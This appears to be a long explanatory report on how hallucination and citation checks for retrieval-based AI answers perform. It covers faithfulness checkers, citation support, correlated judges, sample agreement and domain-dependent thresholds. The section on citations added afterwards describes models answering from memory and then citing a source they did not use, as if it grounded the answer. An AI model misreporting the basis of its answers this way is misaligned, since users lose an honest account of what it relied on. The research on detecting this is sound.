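Comparing the embedding of an answer with the embeddings of its sources takes little compute but is a poor way to find unsupported claims. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set thresholds that would catch about 95% of hallucinations, which are answers with unsupported or false content. At that setting, embedding similarity also flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval, a set of answers from ChatGPT. A score that combined similarity with two other measures flagged 88% of faithful answers in RAGTruth, a set of hand-checked answers from several models. It flagged 50% in a third set, but that set had only about 19 faithful texts.

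When Sinha created hallucinations by swapping answers between questions, the same combined score detected 96% of them with no false alarms. Swapped answers are easy to detect because they are usually about a different subject. Realistic errors keep the source's subject and wording but change a detail, such as a dose, that embeddings tend to represent imprecisely.

On HaluEval, GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge wrongly flagged only 7% of faithful answers but caught just 67% of hallucinations. When Sinha loosened the embedding threshold to catch the same share of hallucinations, the embedding check still flagged about 78% of faithful answers.

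Dedicated checkers do better than embeddings but still make many mistakes. The main public test for them is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so guessing scores 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the best published average as of November 2026 as 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models, scored the same. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a small checker that once led the benchmark, so the top score has risen by only about two points since then.

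An average hides which mistakes a checker makes. Hobbs and Hinson compared their product with two of its component models, both commercial:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Unsupported claims caught on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model A | 89.1% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Commercial model B | 88.4% | 66.3% | 83.3% |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |

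All three did worst on multi-sentence summaries of long news articles, where often only one detail was wrong. Model A caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries and GauntletScore caught 33. A discharge letter or a contract summary could easily contain the same kind of error.

Some well-known leaderboards rank the models that write answers rather than the checkers. Google DeepMind (2024) built one, FACTS Grounding, from 1,719 examples in which the model must rely only on a supplied document. Another, from the company Vectara, uses Vectara's own checker, HHEM, to measure how often models add unsupported content when summarising a text. Hobbs and Hinson quote its table from October 2026, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. These figures include HHEM's mistakes, but they suggest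 that newer models still add unsupported content often enough to justify a check.

### What a faithfulness gate can add

The strongest argument for a faithfulness gate is that it checks the answer. But a similarity score is the same whether the model correctly copies a dose from the retrieved text or makes one up.

Suppose the hospital's assistant makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, and the hospital uses a checker with model A's average accuracy. The checker catches 33 of the 50 and rejects about 104 of the 950 supported claims. This usefully lowers the share of unsupported claims among those released from 5% to about 2%, but about three in four of the rejected claims are supported. If the checker's mistakes are independent, a gate that withholds any answer containing a rejected claim will withhold about 37% of fully supported four-claim answers.

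Mulakkayala and colleagues found a similar pattern in real answers. Their judge was good at ranking claims, with an AUROC of 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but 60% of the claims it flagged had no error marked by the human annotators. An earlier check had picked out these answers as suspicious, so unsupported claims were unusually common. In ordinary use, false alarms would probably make up an even larger share of the flagged claims.

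A system can also delete the unsupported claims and release the rest. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried this on 916 answers, and it reduced the share rated unfaithful by 39, 26 or 4 percentage points, depending on which of three models was the judge. The deletions left an average of 64% of the text. The system also edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had found clean.

In the pharmacy example, deleting the unsupported claim that patients in kidney failure need no change of dose would raise the faithfulness score from 0.75 to 1, because the other three claims all have support. The pharmacist asked about a patient in kidney failure, but the answer would still give the usual dose of 500 mg every eight hours and would no longer mention the kidneys.

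## Does a citation show that a claim is true?

A citation points readers to a source, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. Software can usually confirm that the source exists and is on topic, but it is much less reliable at judging whether the source supports the claim. Even if the source does support the claim, the claim can be wrong.

### Five questions about a citation

The table lists the questions a citation check can ask, roughly from easiest to hardest.

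| Question | How software can check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the page or request the web address | It may be about something else |
| Is it on topic? | Use a similarity score or an LLM judge | It may not contain the claim |
| Does it support the claim? | Have an entailment model or LLM judge read both | It may be wrong, withdrawn or about another case |
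| Is the claim true? | Compare other sources, dates and status (a partial test) | The model may not have used the source |
| Did the model use the source? | Change the source and ask again | The source may still be wrong |

The pharmacist's answer cites the standard adult page. That page exists, covers the drug and contains the sentence, and the model found the sentence there, so the citation could pass every test in the table except the one for whether the claim is true.

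### Sources that don't exist

In a closed collection like the hospital's, software can check that a source exists by comparing each citation with the list of retrieved passages. This is harder when a model searches the web and writes out the addresses itself. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used 100 research questions to test ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, built on models from 2024 and 2025. They requested every cited address and searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for those that failed. They counted a failed address as a real page that had since been removed if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't.

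Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses failed to open and 3–13% appeared to be invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates in its "deep research" mode, which searches many times and writes a long report, citing an average of 113 addresses per question. For OpenAI's deep research product, only 3.5% of addresses appeared to be invented, but 10.1% failed to open. Rao and colleagues describe their figures for invented addresses as lower bounds, but they may have counted some real pages as invented because the archive is incomplete.

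In a second test, three models answered 2,177 questions written by experts. On healthcare questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dead links are largely fixable. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a link checker and let them correct their citations, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1% for each model. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The checker couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a website blocked automated visits, but most of those sampled were live or merely blocked. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Removing dead links with ordinary code is therefore safer than relying on the model to do it.

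### Relevant sources that don't support the claim

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then split the report into sentences, matched them with their citations and opened the cited pages. An LLM judge checked whether each page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates.

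For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of sources were on topic, but the sources supported only 39–77% of the claims. The table shows results for some of these models.

| Model | Working links | On-topic sources | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
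| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A gate that checked only links and topics would pass nearly all of GPT-5.4's citations, although more than half failed the support check. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, so these rates may not describe current products.

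More searching seemed to make the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (requests to an outside tool, such as a search engine). As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. About half of GPT-5.4's fall came between limits of 2 and 10 calls. Most of the sources stayed on topic throughout. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

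Some of these results may come from small samples. The published percentages for two tool calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for Opus 4.6 is weaker. In the main test, the reported percentages of questions that led to a cited report include 83.3% and 96.7%. Neither is possible with 130 questions, but both are possible with 30, so each model may have answered only some of the 130 questions.

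### Why the failure rate may be too high

Several choices in the method could make the models' citations look worse than they are. For example, if a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software also applies it to all the preceding sentences that have none. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link, meant only for the last sentence, and the linked page supports only that sentence, the software records one success and three failures. Longer reports may contain more paragraphs like this, which could explain part of the decline with more searching.

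The amount of text the judge reads can also affect the result. For the topic check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words). They don't say whether they did the same for the support check. If they did, the judge would have missed any evidence further down the page. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that cutting passages to a fixed length inflated the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

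The support check also gave a claim a score of zero if the judge was uncertain. This is a cautious rule for a gate, but the failures therefore include claims the judge couldn't resolve. Onweller and colleagues call the result "factual accuracy", although a true claim also fails if its citation doesn't support it.

The judge probably rejects many good citations. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models as judges using the same basic pipeline. They took a report on 25 topics and inserted errors into about 60% of its claims. For example, they changed a correct statement about the Taylor series to call it a finite sum, though the cited textbook defines it as infinite. People reviewed the correct label for each of the 624 claim-source pairs.

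On average, the judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest errors and nearly all of those with the most obvious ones. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims, depending on the judge. If $p$ is the true share of supported citations, $m$ is the share of these that the judge wrongly rejects, and $a$ is the share of unsupported citations it accepts, then

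$$\text{measured support}=p(1-m)+(1-p)a$$

If a judge wrongly rejects 30% of supported citations and accepts 5% of unsupported ones, a model whose true support rate is 66% would score 0.66 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.05, or 48%. GPT-5.4 got that score in the main test. Leung and colleagues used a single, deliberately difficult document, so the correction for ordinary reports could be smaller.

Both papers come from the consultancy PwC, and several people worked on both. PwC advises companies on AI, so it could benefit if they believe AI citations need checking. However, the second paper casts doubt on the first one's most striking numbers, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% with the same method. The exact failure rates are doubtful, but the large difference between how often citations are on topic and how often they support the claim is probably real.

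### Similar results from other tests

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) reports a similar difference, measured with another method. It describes a Georgia Institute of Technology team's entry in the 2026 LongEval competition, which gave each system a question and ten scientific papers, some of them irrelevant. On average, the organisers had marked as relevant 90% of the papers that GPT-5.5 Thinking cited and 100% of those that Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking cited. But according to an LLM judge, the cited papers supported only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Opus 4.7's.

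The judge also compared the claims with all ten papers, which raised GPT-5.5's score to 56% and Opus 4.7's to 55%. So in some of GPT-5.5's failures, the model seems to have cited the wrong paper when another contained the evidence. Most of Opus 4.7's unsupported claims had no support in any of the papers. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models answered mainly from their training. That is plausible, but the test can't establish it, because the judge followed the RAGAS procedure, which can also count reasonable inferences as unsupported. They also used only 47 questions and one judge, and did not compare its decisions with human ones.

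They also tried to improve a system built on a smaller open model, Gemma 4 31B, by filtering out weak passages before it answered and removing unsupported citations afterwards. The share of claims that the cited papers supported rose from 74% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, and the answers became less relevant to the questions.

AI search engines were already citing sources poorly in 2023. Rao and colleagues cite an audit from that year by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The products it tested are now several generations old.

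### Where the errors start

A failed citation check can mean that the model invented a claim or that it lost track of a good source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in three open-source research systems. Each system divides the work among several models, called agents. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and one, called the orchestrator, assembles the final report.

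For each faulty sentence in a report, an LLM judge searched the text the orchestrator had received for support. If it found none, it recorded the claim as invented. If it found support, it checked whether the orchestrator had carried over the right citations. If the orchestrator had made no mistake, the judge repeated the process with the agent that had supplied the text.

| System | Claims with supporting citations | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were invented claims |
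|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most failures were missing or incomplete citations for claims that were supported by the material the agent had received. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the original sources. TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. If a bank blocked every claim whose citation failed, it would mostly remove supported but badly referenced claims from the first two systems' reports and invented claims from TrajectoryKit's.

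Agents were most accurate when they handled one document at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents had a problem, compared with 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents. Hirsch and colleagues tried giving the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes and, separately, telling it not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of properly cited claims from about 65% to 70% over 50 questions. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so part of the gain could be chance.

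The tracing results are approximate because they come from 20 questions per system, and the judge's labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

### How much the judge matters

The share of citations judged unsupported can vary several-fold depending on the judge. Goo and colleagues applied five automatic judges to the same cited answers from scientific research systems. The most lenient judge marked about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked up to 18%. On a separate set with human labels, the lenient judge accepted 90% of supported claims but flagged only 54% of unsupported ones. The strict judge flagged 97% of unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of supported ones, so false alarms probably account for much of the higher rate it reported.

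The judges also flagged different citations. When Goo and colleagues compared three of them, another judge accepted 60–80% of the citations that one judge flagged. A company that changes its judge could therefore see a similar number of alerts, but mostly for different claims.

An automatic scorer's accuracy on one kind of text is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight scorers on answers that people had labelled as supported or not. One entailment model had an AUROC of 0.90 on short factual claims but 0.53, close to guessing, on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words, did best on the long answers with 0.91 but reached only 0.69 on the short claims. MiniCheck was steadier, at 0.88 and 0.85. An LLM judge also avoided a large drop, but it cost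 about 100 times as much and wasn't the best on every dataset.

Goo and colleagues tried to make an imperfect judge safer by choosing its threshold with a method called conformal prediction. The developer collects citations that people have labelled as unsupported, scores them with the judge and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With 99 labelled citations and a target of catching 90%, the threshold is the 90th score. The system flags any citation that scores at or below the threshold. If new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, each has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

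The guarantee depends on that resemblance. The researchers set their threshold using unrelated passages from the same research paper, which are easy to reject. The judge gave these an average score of 0.20, but gave 0.50 to unsupported claims that people had labelled in another dataset. A threshold that should have caught 90% of unsupported citations caught only 37% of these harder ones. The kidney dose cited to the adult page would probably be a hard case too, because the drug and the wording match.

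### Supported by the wrong source

Like faithfulness checks, support checks can't detect when a source is outdated or mistaken. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev et al., 2026) tested five models on 198 questions about cryptocurrencies, where facts change quickly. Only 1–6% of the factual claims had no basis in the retrieved data, and 87–97% of claims had citations. But 5–17% of the answers used outdated information or left out the relevant date, and 6–10% failed to deal with a conflict between sources.

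In one case, a model gave a token's highest ever price as $0.195, although another tool had returned $0.1812. Either figure would pass a support check if the model cited the matching source. Software can look for such conflicts and reject pages past their review date. The hospital could block its withdrawn kidney page this way if someone had recorded the withdrawal. But a page that is wrong and still officially in force would pass.

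### Citations added afterwards

A model can also answer from its training and then attach a source that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful only if the source supports the statement and also influenced it. If a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it can cite a page containing that fact without having used the page, and a reader who opens the page can't tell.

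The researchers looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a passage the model had not cited, and asked the question again. When the same phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in up to 57% of cases, compared with 12% when they added the phrase to a random document. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one old model.

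In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added checks for how often it would cite the altered passage anyway. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

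This happened with 9–15% of the cited claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three versions of the model to search and give correct answers, but these did no better, probably because citations did not affect the training rewards.

The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't prove that the original citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions. Neither study tested a current frontier model.

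A more direct test is to change a dose in a test copy of the hospital's guidance and ask the question again. If the assistant still gives the old dose and cites the changed page, it is answering from memory. A supporting page is useful to a pharmacist who only wants to verify a dose, whether or not the model used it. Whether the model used the page matters more to a bank that has to explain what its system relied on.

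### What a citation gate can justify

A citation gate works best for blocking answers with missing sources. In a closed collection, software can check for missing sources with a simple lookup that is almost never wrong. A gate can also block plainly irrelevant sources, but its threshold should be lenient because judges can reject relevant ones. In the test by Leung and colleagues, 79% of the sources were relevant, but the judges accepted only 43–72%.

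When a source exists and is on topic but fails the support check, the system can look for a better source before it withholds the claim. Goo and colleagues' tool searches the other retrieved passages, checks the best candidate and moves the citation if that passage supports the claim. Otherwise, it leaves the sentence in place and marks it as unverified. In a test where a supporting passage was always available, a simple keyword search ranked it first 69% of the time. But in real answers, most of the truly unsupported claims had no supporting passage available. The researchers warn against using the tool as the only check where safety is critical, and say experts should review the sentences it flags.

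A citation also helps readers check an answer, especially if the system displays the relevant passage with its heading, date and scope. In the pharmacy example, if the pharmacist saw the heading "standard adult dosing" beside the dose, they might notice that the page doesn't cover kidney failure.

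## Do several checks together work better than one?

Several checks are safer than one only if they miss different errors. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 100 wrong answers, and each of two checks misses 20 of them. If the checks fail independently, both miss about 4 (20% of 20). If bad searches cause both to miss the same 20, the second check catches nothing extra. For cases in between, the share that both miss is $0.04+0.16r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for identical ones.

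Combining checks can also reduce coverage. If two checks each wrongly reject 20 of 100 right answers, a gate that requires an answer to pass both withholds 36 right answers when the checks are independent and 20 when they are identical.

### Judges that share mistakes

Running the same check with several models gives much less protection than it would if the models made independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another. A faithfulness check makes the same kind of judgement. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to do this on fewer than one item.

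The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where $k$ is the number of models:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}\approx 2.2$$

The result could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many similar models a developer added. In the hospital example, with a correlation of 0.39, about 10 of the 100 errors get past both checks instead of 4.

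A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other datasets the vote did worse than the best model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are differences of opinion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two answers was better. Ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove the shared errors.

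### When every sample uses the same bad text

Checks that compare several sampled answers have a related weakness, because the samples usually share one search. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, calls the resulting failure retrieval-state lock-in. If $q$ is the question, $c$ a set of retrieved passages and $r$ an answer, then

$$P(r\mid q)=\sum_c P(r\mid q,c)\,P(c\mid q)$$

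When the search returns the same passages almost every time, one term dominates the sum, so drawing more samples shows only how much the model's answer varies with those passages. If the passages are about the wrong person, or the search finds nothing and the model falls back on its training, the samples can agree on a wrong answer.

Julka tested two systems on six sets of medical and general-knowledge questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question. One system used ordinary embedding search. The other searched a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things joined by labelled relationships, and fell back on embedding search when the graph was little help.

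One question was which pharaoh gave his name to the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument at Abydos. The answer is Seti I. The graph search instead selected Ramesses II, who completed the temple and built his own nearby, and all five samples named him. The embedding system made the same mistake.

Julka scored each answer with three kinds of check. The answer check measures how much the samples differ. The evidence check uses an entailment model to count how many of the $K$ retrieved passages support the answer ($n_E$) or contradict it ($n_C$), and computes

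$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{n_E-n_C}{K}\right)$$

The retrieval check measures how well the graph connects the things named in the question to the answer. A higher score means more risk on all three checks. The table compares the temple question with one about which country skipped the 1991 Baltic Cup, a football tournament. The answer key lists Belarus, but the system answered Estonia.

| Check | Sign of risk | Temple | Baltic Cup |
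|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | The samples disagree | About 0 | About 0 |
| Evidence | The passages contradict the answer | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrieval | The graph barely connects question and answer | 0.44 | 0.00 |

For the temple, only the evidence check raised an alarm. The retrieval score stayed below the threshold of 0.5 because the graph links Ramesses II to the site. For the Baltic Cup, all three checks passed a wrong answer because the retrieved text appeared to support it.

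### How common silent errors are

Julka calls a wrong answer silent if the five samples show no measurable disagreement. Silent errors made up 42% of the graph system's 339 errors and 59% of the embedding system's 280. A method that measures only disagreement cannot separate these errors from correct answers on which the samples also agree.

The share of errors that were silent varied widely between datasets. In the graph system, it ranged from 8% on a set of clinical questions, with only 12 errors, to 67% on a medical set with yes, no or maybe answers, where samples can easily agree by chance. Taking more samples helped only a little. On one general-knowledge set, 79% of the embedding system's errors were silent with five samples and 68% with 20, though the second test used fewer questions.

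These rates are upper limits on how often lock-in occurs, because a model can also repeat an error when it learned the wrong fact in training, and an ambiguous question or a faulty answer key can make a consistent answer look wrong. In the graph system, 52 of the 141 silent errors also had no record of how the search went. The other 89, most of the total, all came from searches that had found something.

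In a deliberately harsh test, Julka switched off the fallback to embedding search and several other aids. Accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 94.6% to 67.0%. Of the 66 errors, 48 were silent, and in all 48 the search had returned nothing usable. The answer check's AUROC fell to 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so answers with more agreement were more likely to be wrong. A simple rule that withholds the answer after an empty search would have stopped all 48 silent errors.

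### Requiring all three checks to pass

Julka's gate releases an answer only if its disagreement score is in the lower half of the scores for its dataset and its evidence and retrieval scores are both at most 0.5. It withholds any answer for which the graph gives no retrieval score. The table shows the results for the graph system.

| Questions | Answers | Correct with no gate | Released | Released and correct |
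|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 223 | 94.6% | 48 | 48 |
| PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe) | 100 | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 238 | 60.5% | 6 | 5 |
| HotpotQA, shared collection | 218 | 66.5% | 26 | 21 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 244 | 68.9% | 4 | 4 |
| MuSiQue | 94 | 39.4% | 2 | 1 |
| All | 1,117 | 69.7% | 86 | 79 |

Of the answers the gate released, 91.9% were correct, compared with 69.7% when the system released everything, but the gate released only 7.7% of answers. It let through 7 of the 339 wrong answers and withheld 699 of the 778 correct ones.

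More than half of the released answers came from RealMedQA, the easiest dataset and the one Julka used to tune the retrieval check. On the other five datasets, 31 of the 38 released answers were correct (81.6%), compared with 63.4% without the gate. The gate still appears to help after adjusting for differences between datasets, with the odds of being correct 3.4 times as high for released answers as for withheld ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11).

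A single check produced most of the improvement. When Julka set a threshold on disagreement alone to release the same number of answers, 81.4% were correct, so the two extra checks added about ten percentage points across all six sets. That gain is worthwhile if errors are very serious, but it amounts to about nine more correct answers out of 86 released.

GPT-4o-mini both wrote and marked the answers. A different model, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with 92–99% of the marks and confirmed all 48 released clinical answers, but no clinician reviewed them. Julka says the clinical result is not evidence that the system is safe.

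### What low correlation leaves out

The three scores were at most weakly correlated, with coefficients of 0.03 between the answer and evidence scores, −0.10 between evidence and retrieval, and −0.27 between answer and retrieval. These figures don't establish the independence that the opening arithmetic requires, because Julka calculated them over right and wrong answers together, and safety depends on whether the checks miss the same wrong answers.

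A score can also be uncorrelated with the others because it contains little information, like a coin toss. On RealMedQA, the evidence score was exactly neutral for 74% of answers. The retrieval score had an AUROC of 0.76 on that dataset, but only 0.38 to 0.54 on the two HotpotQA sets and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

This affects how to read another of Julka's results, that the evidence and retrieval checks flagged 134 of the 141 silent errors (95%). Of the roughly 560 answers in the lower half for disagreement, only 86 passed both checks. The checks caught so many silent errors largely because they rejected about 85% of all the answers on which the samples mostly agreed, including many correct ones.

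### Combining checks into one score

A gate can instead add several signals together, so that a strong one makes up for a weak one. In Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, the system answers from five passages and computes

$$\text{confidence}=0.7\,S_1+0.05\,S_2+0.25\,S_3$$

$S_1$ is the model's certainty, measured by token probabilities or, for models that don't provide them, by the share of three sampled answers that match the most common one. $S_2$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the evidence, and $S_3$ measures how widely the reranker's scores vary. If the confidence is below 0.6, the system retrieves five more passages and tries again, up to three rounds in total.

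With Claude Haiku on 200 TriviaQA questions, 139 answers reached the threshold, and 80 of them (57.6%) exactly matched the answer key. None of the 61 answers below the threshold did. A gate at this threshold would therefore have withheld no answer marked correct, but 59 of the 139 answers it released would have been marked wrong. A hospital could not accept that error rate, even though the score ranked the answers well.

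The true error rate is probably lower, because exact matching rejects "Wichita, Kansas" when the answer key has "Wichita". The same problem may exaggerate the separation. If a model words an answer differently each time, its samples can appear to disagree and its final answer can fail to match the key, even when every version is correct.

The extra signals did not improve the ranking. The table compares the AUROC of the combined score with that of model certainty alone.

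| Model and questions | Combined score | Certainty alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.600 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | 0.644 | 0.651 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.682 | 0.769 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.776 |

For Claude Haiku, the evidence signal scored below 0.4 on its own, so it pointed the wrong way. Kamthan attributes this to comparing answers of a few words with long passages. The reranker signal had the wrong sign in the original design, and Kamthan found the error only by testing that signal separately.

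The weights also make the system vulnerable to lock-in. Three matching samples contribute 0.7, which passes the threshold regardless of the other signals. If three sampled answers to the pharmacist's question were all "500 mg every eight hours", the system would release that answer without searching again.

Other attempts to merge scores had mixed results. Julka's average of the rankings from the three checks beat the best single check on only two of the six datasets. *PARALLAX* (2026) used logistic regression to combine four hallucination detectors. This helped on a dataset where the individual detectors were strong, but lowered performance on two where they were weak, including RAGTruth. Joren and colleagues' gate, which combines sufficiency with confidence, produced a modest gain.

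### Detectors that can abstain

A combined detector can also abstain on the cases where it is least certain. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) built such a detector from two entailment models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and simple features such as text length and word overlap. A small classifier turns these into a probability that a text contains unsupported content, which they calibrate on labelled examples.

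They tested the detector on HaluEval and measured precision, the share of its warnings that were correct. Letting the detector abstain on about 10% of cases raised precision from 71% to 80% for summaries, from 71% to 78% for dialogue and from 98.4% to 99.8% for answers to questions. Someone still has to review the cases where it abstains.

After this change, the detector raised fewer false alarms, but the published figures for summaries imply that it also caught fewer of the unsupported ones, about 77%, down from 85%. A hospital that looked only at precision would think the detector had become safer.

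Using both entailment models instead of DeBERTa alone raised F1 on summaries from 0.750 to 0.768, a small gain for running a second model that does the same job. Goswami and Kurra tested the detector only on clean, relevant source texts, not on the irrelevant or misleading passages that a real search returns.

### Adding a different kind of check

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, shows how three signals can fail together and how a fourth can catch the error. The paper's gate averaged the agreement between three samples, the stability of the answer when the question was reworded, and the share of the answer's words that appeared in the sources. It withheld answers whose average fell below 0.45.

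With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, this gate let through 7 of 10 answers to questions whose sources contradicted each other. The models had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, so all three signals were high enough to pass. Instructing the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all ten, but also led to one refusal among ten answerable questions.

Adding the gate to the instruction did not improve either of these two models' scores. Each scored 98% across all 50 questions, with or without the gate. The gate was more useful with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which followed the instruction less reliably. On 100 questions with no source text, that model abstained 62 times with the instruction alone and every time with the gate. All three models are old, and ten questions of each type are too few to estimate error rates.

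If the samples agree but another check flags the answer, Julka suggests that the system could block the person or thing its search settled on, search again, and see whether the answer changes. Nobody has yet tested this as a gate.

In the pharmacy, the similarity score, agreement between samples and a sentence-only faithfulness check would all pass the wrong dose for a kidney patient, because all three depend on the standard adult page. Adding another judge that reads the same sentence and page would probably not help. A sufficiency check or a comparison with a separate medicines database would be more likely to catch the error.

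## Why does a threshold set in one domain fail in another?

A threshold is a fixed number, but its effect depends on which questions people ask and what scores those questions get. When either changes, the same threshold can let through many more bad answers without any component breaking.

### What a threshold delivers

Call a question answerable if the document collection contains its answer. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that are answerable, $a$ the share of answerable questions that pass the threshold, and $b$ the share of unanswerable questions that pass. Bayes' rule gives the share of passed questions that are answerable:

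$$P(\text{answerable}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}$$

Suppose the hospital tests a threshold on 1,000 questions from its pharmacists. The collection contains answers to 800 of them, and the threshold passes 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The hospital then uses the same threshold on a children's ward, where the collection contains answers to only 40% of questions because it includes few of the ward's documents.

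| Setting (1,000 questions) | Answerable and passed | Unanswerable and passed | Coverage | Share of passed questions that are answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 720 | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Children's ward, same pass rates | 360 | 120 | 48% | 75% |
| Children's ward, half of unanswerable questions pass | 360 | 300 | 66% | 55% |

The last row is plausible if most of the ward's unanswerable questions are near misses, such as questions about a child's dose of a drug when the collection has only the adult dose. Coverage is higher in this row than in the one above, so a manager who monitored only coverage would think the gate was working better.

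The odds form of the rule separates the two causes:

$$\frac{P(\text{answerable}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unanswerable}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

In the pharmacy, the odds are 4 × 4.5, or 18 to 1. On the ward, the different mix of questions alone lowers the odds to 3 to 1, and the higher pass rate for unanswerable questions then lowers them to 1.2 to 1.

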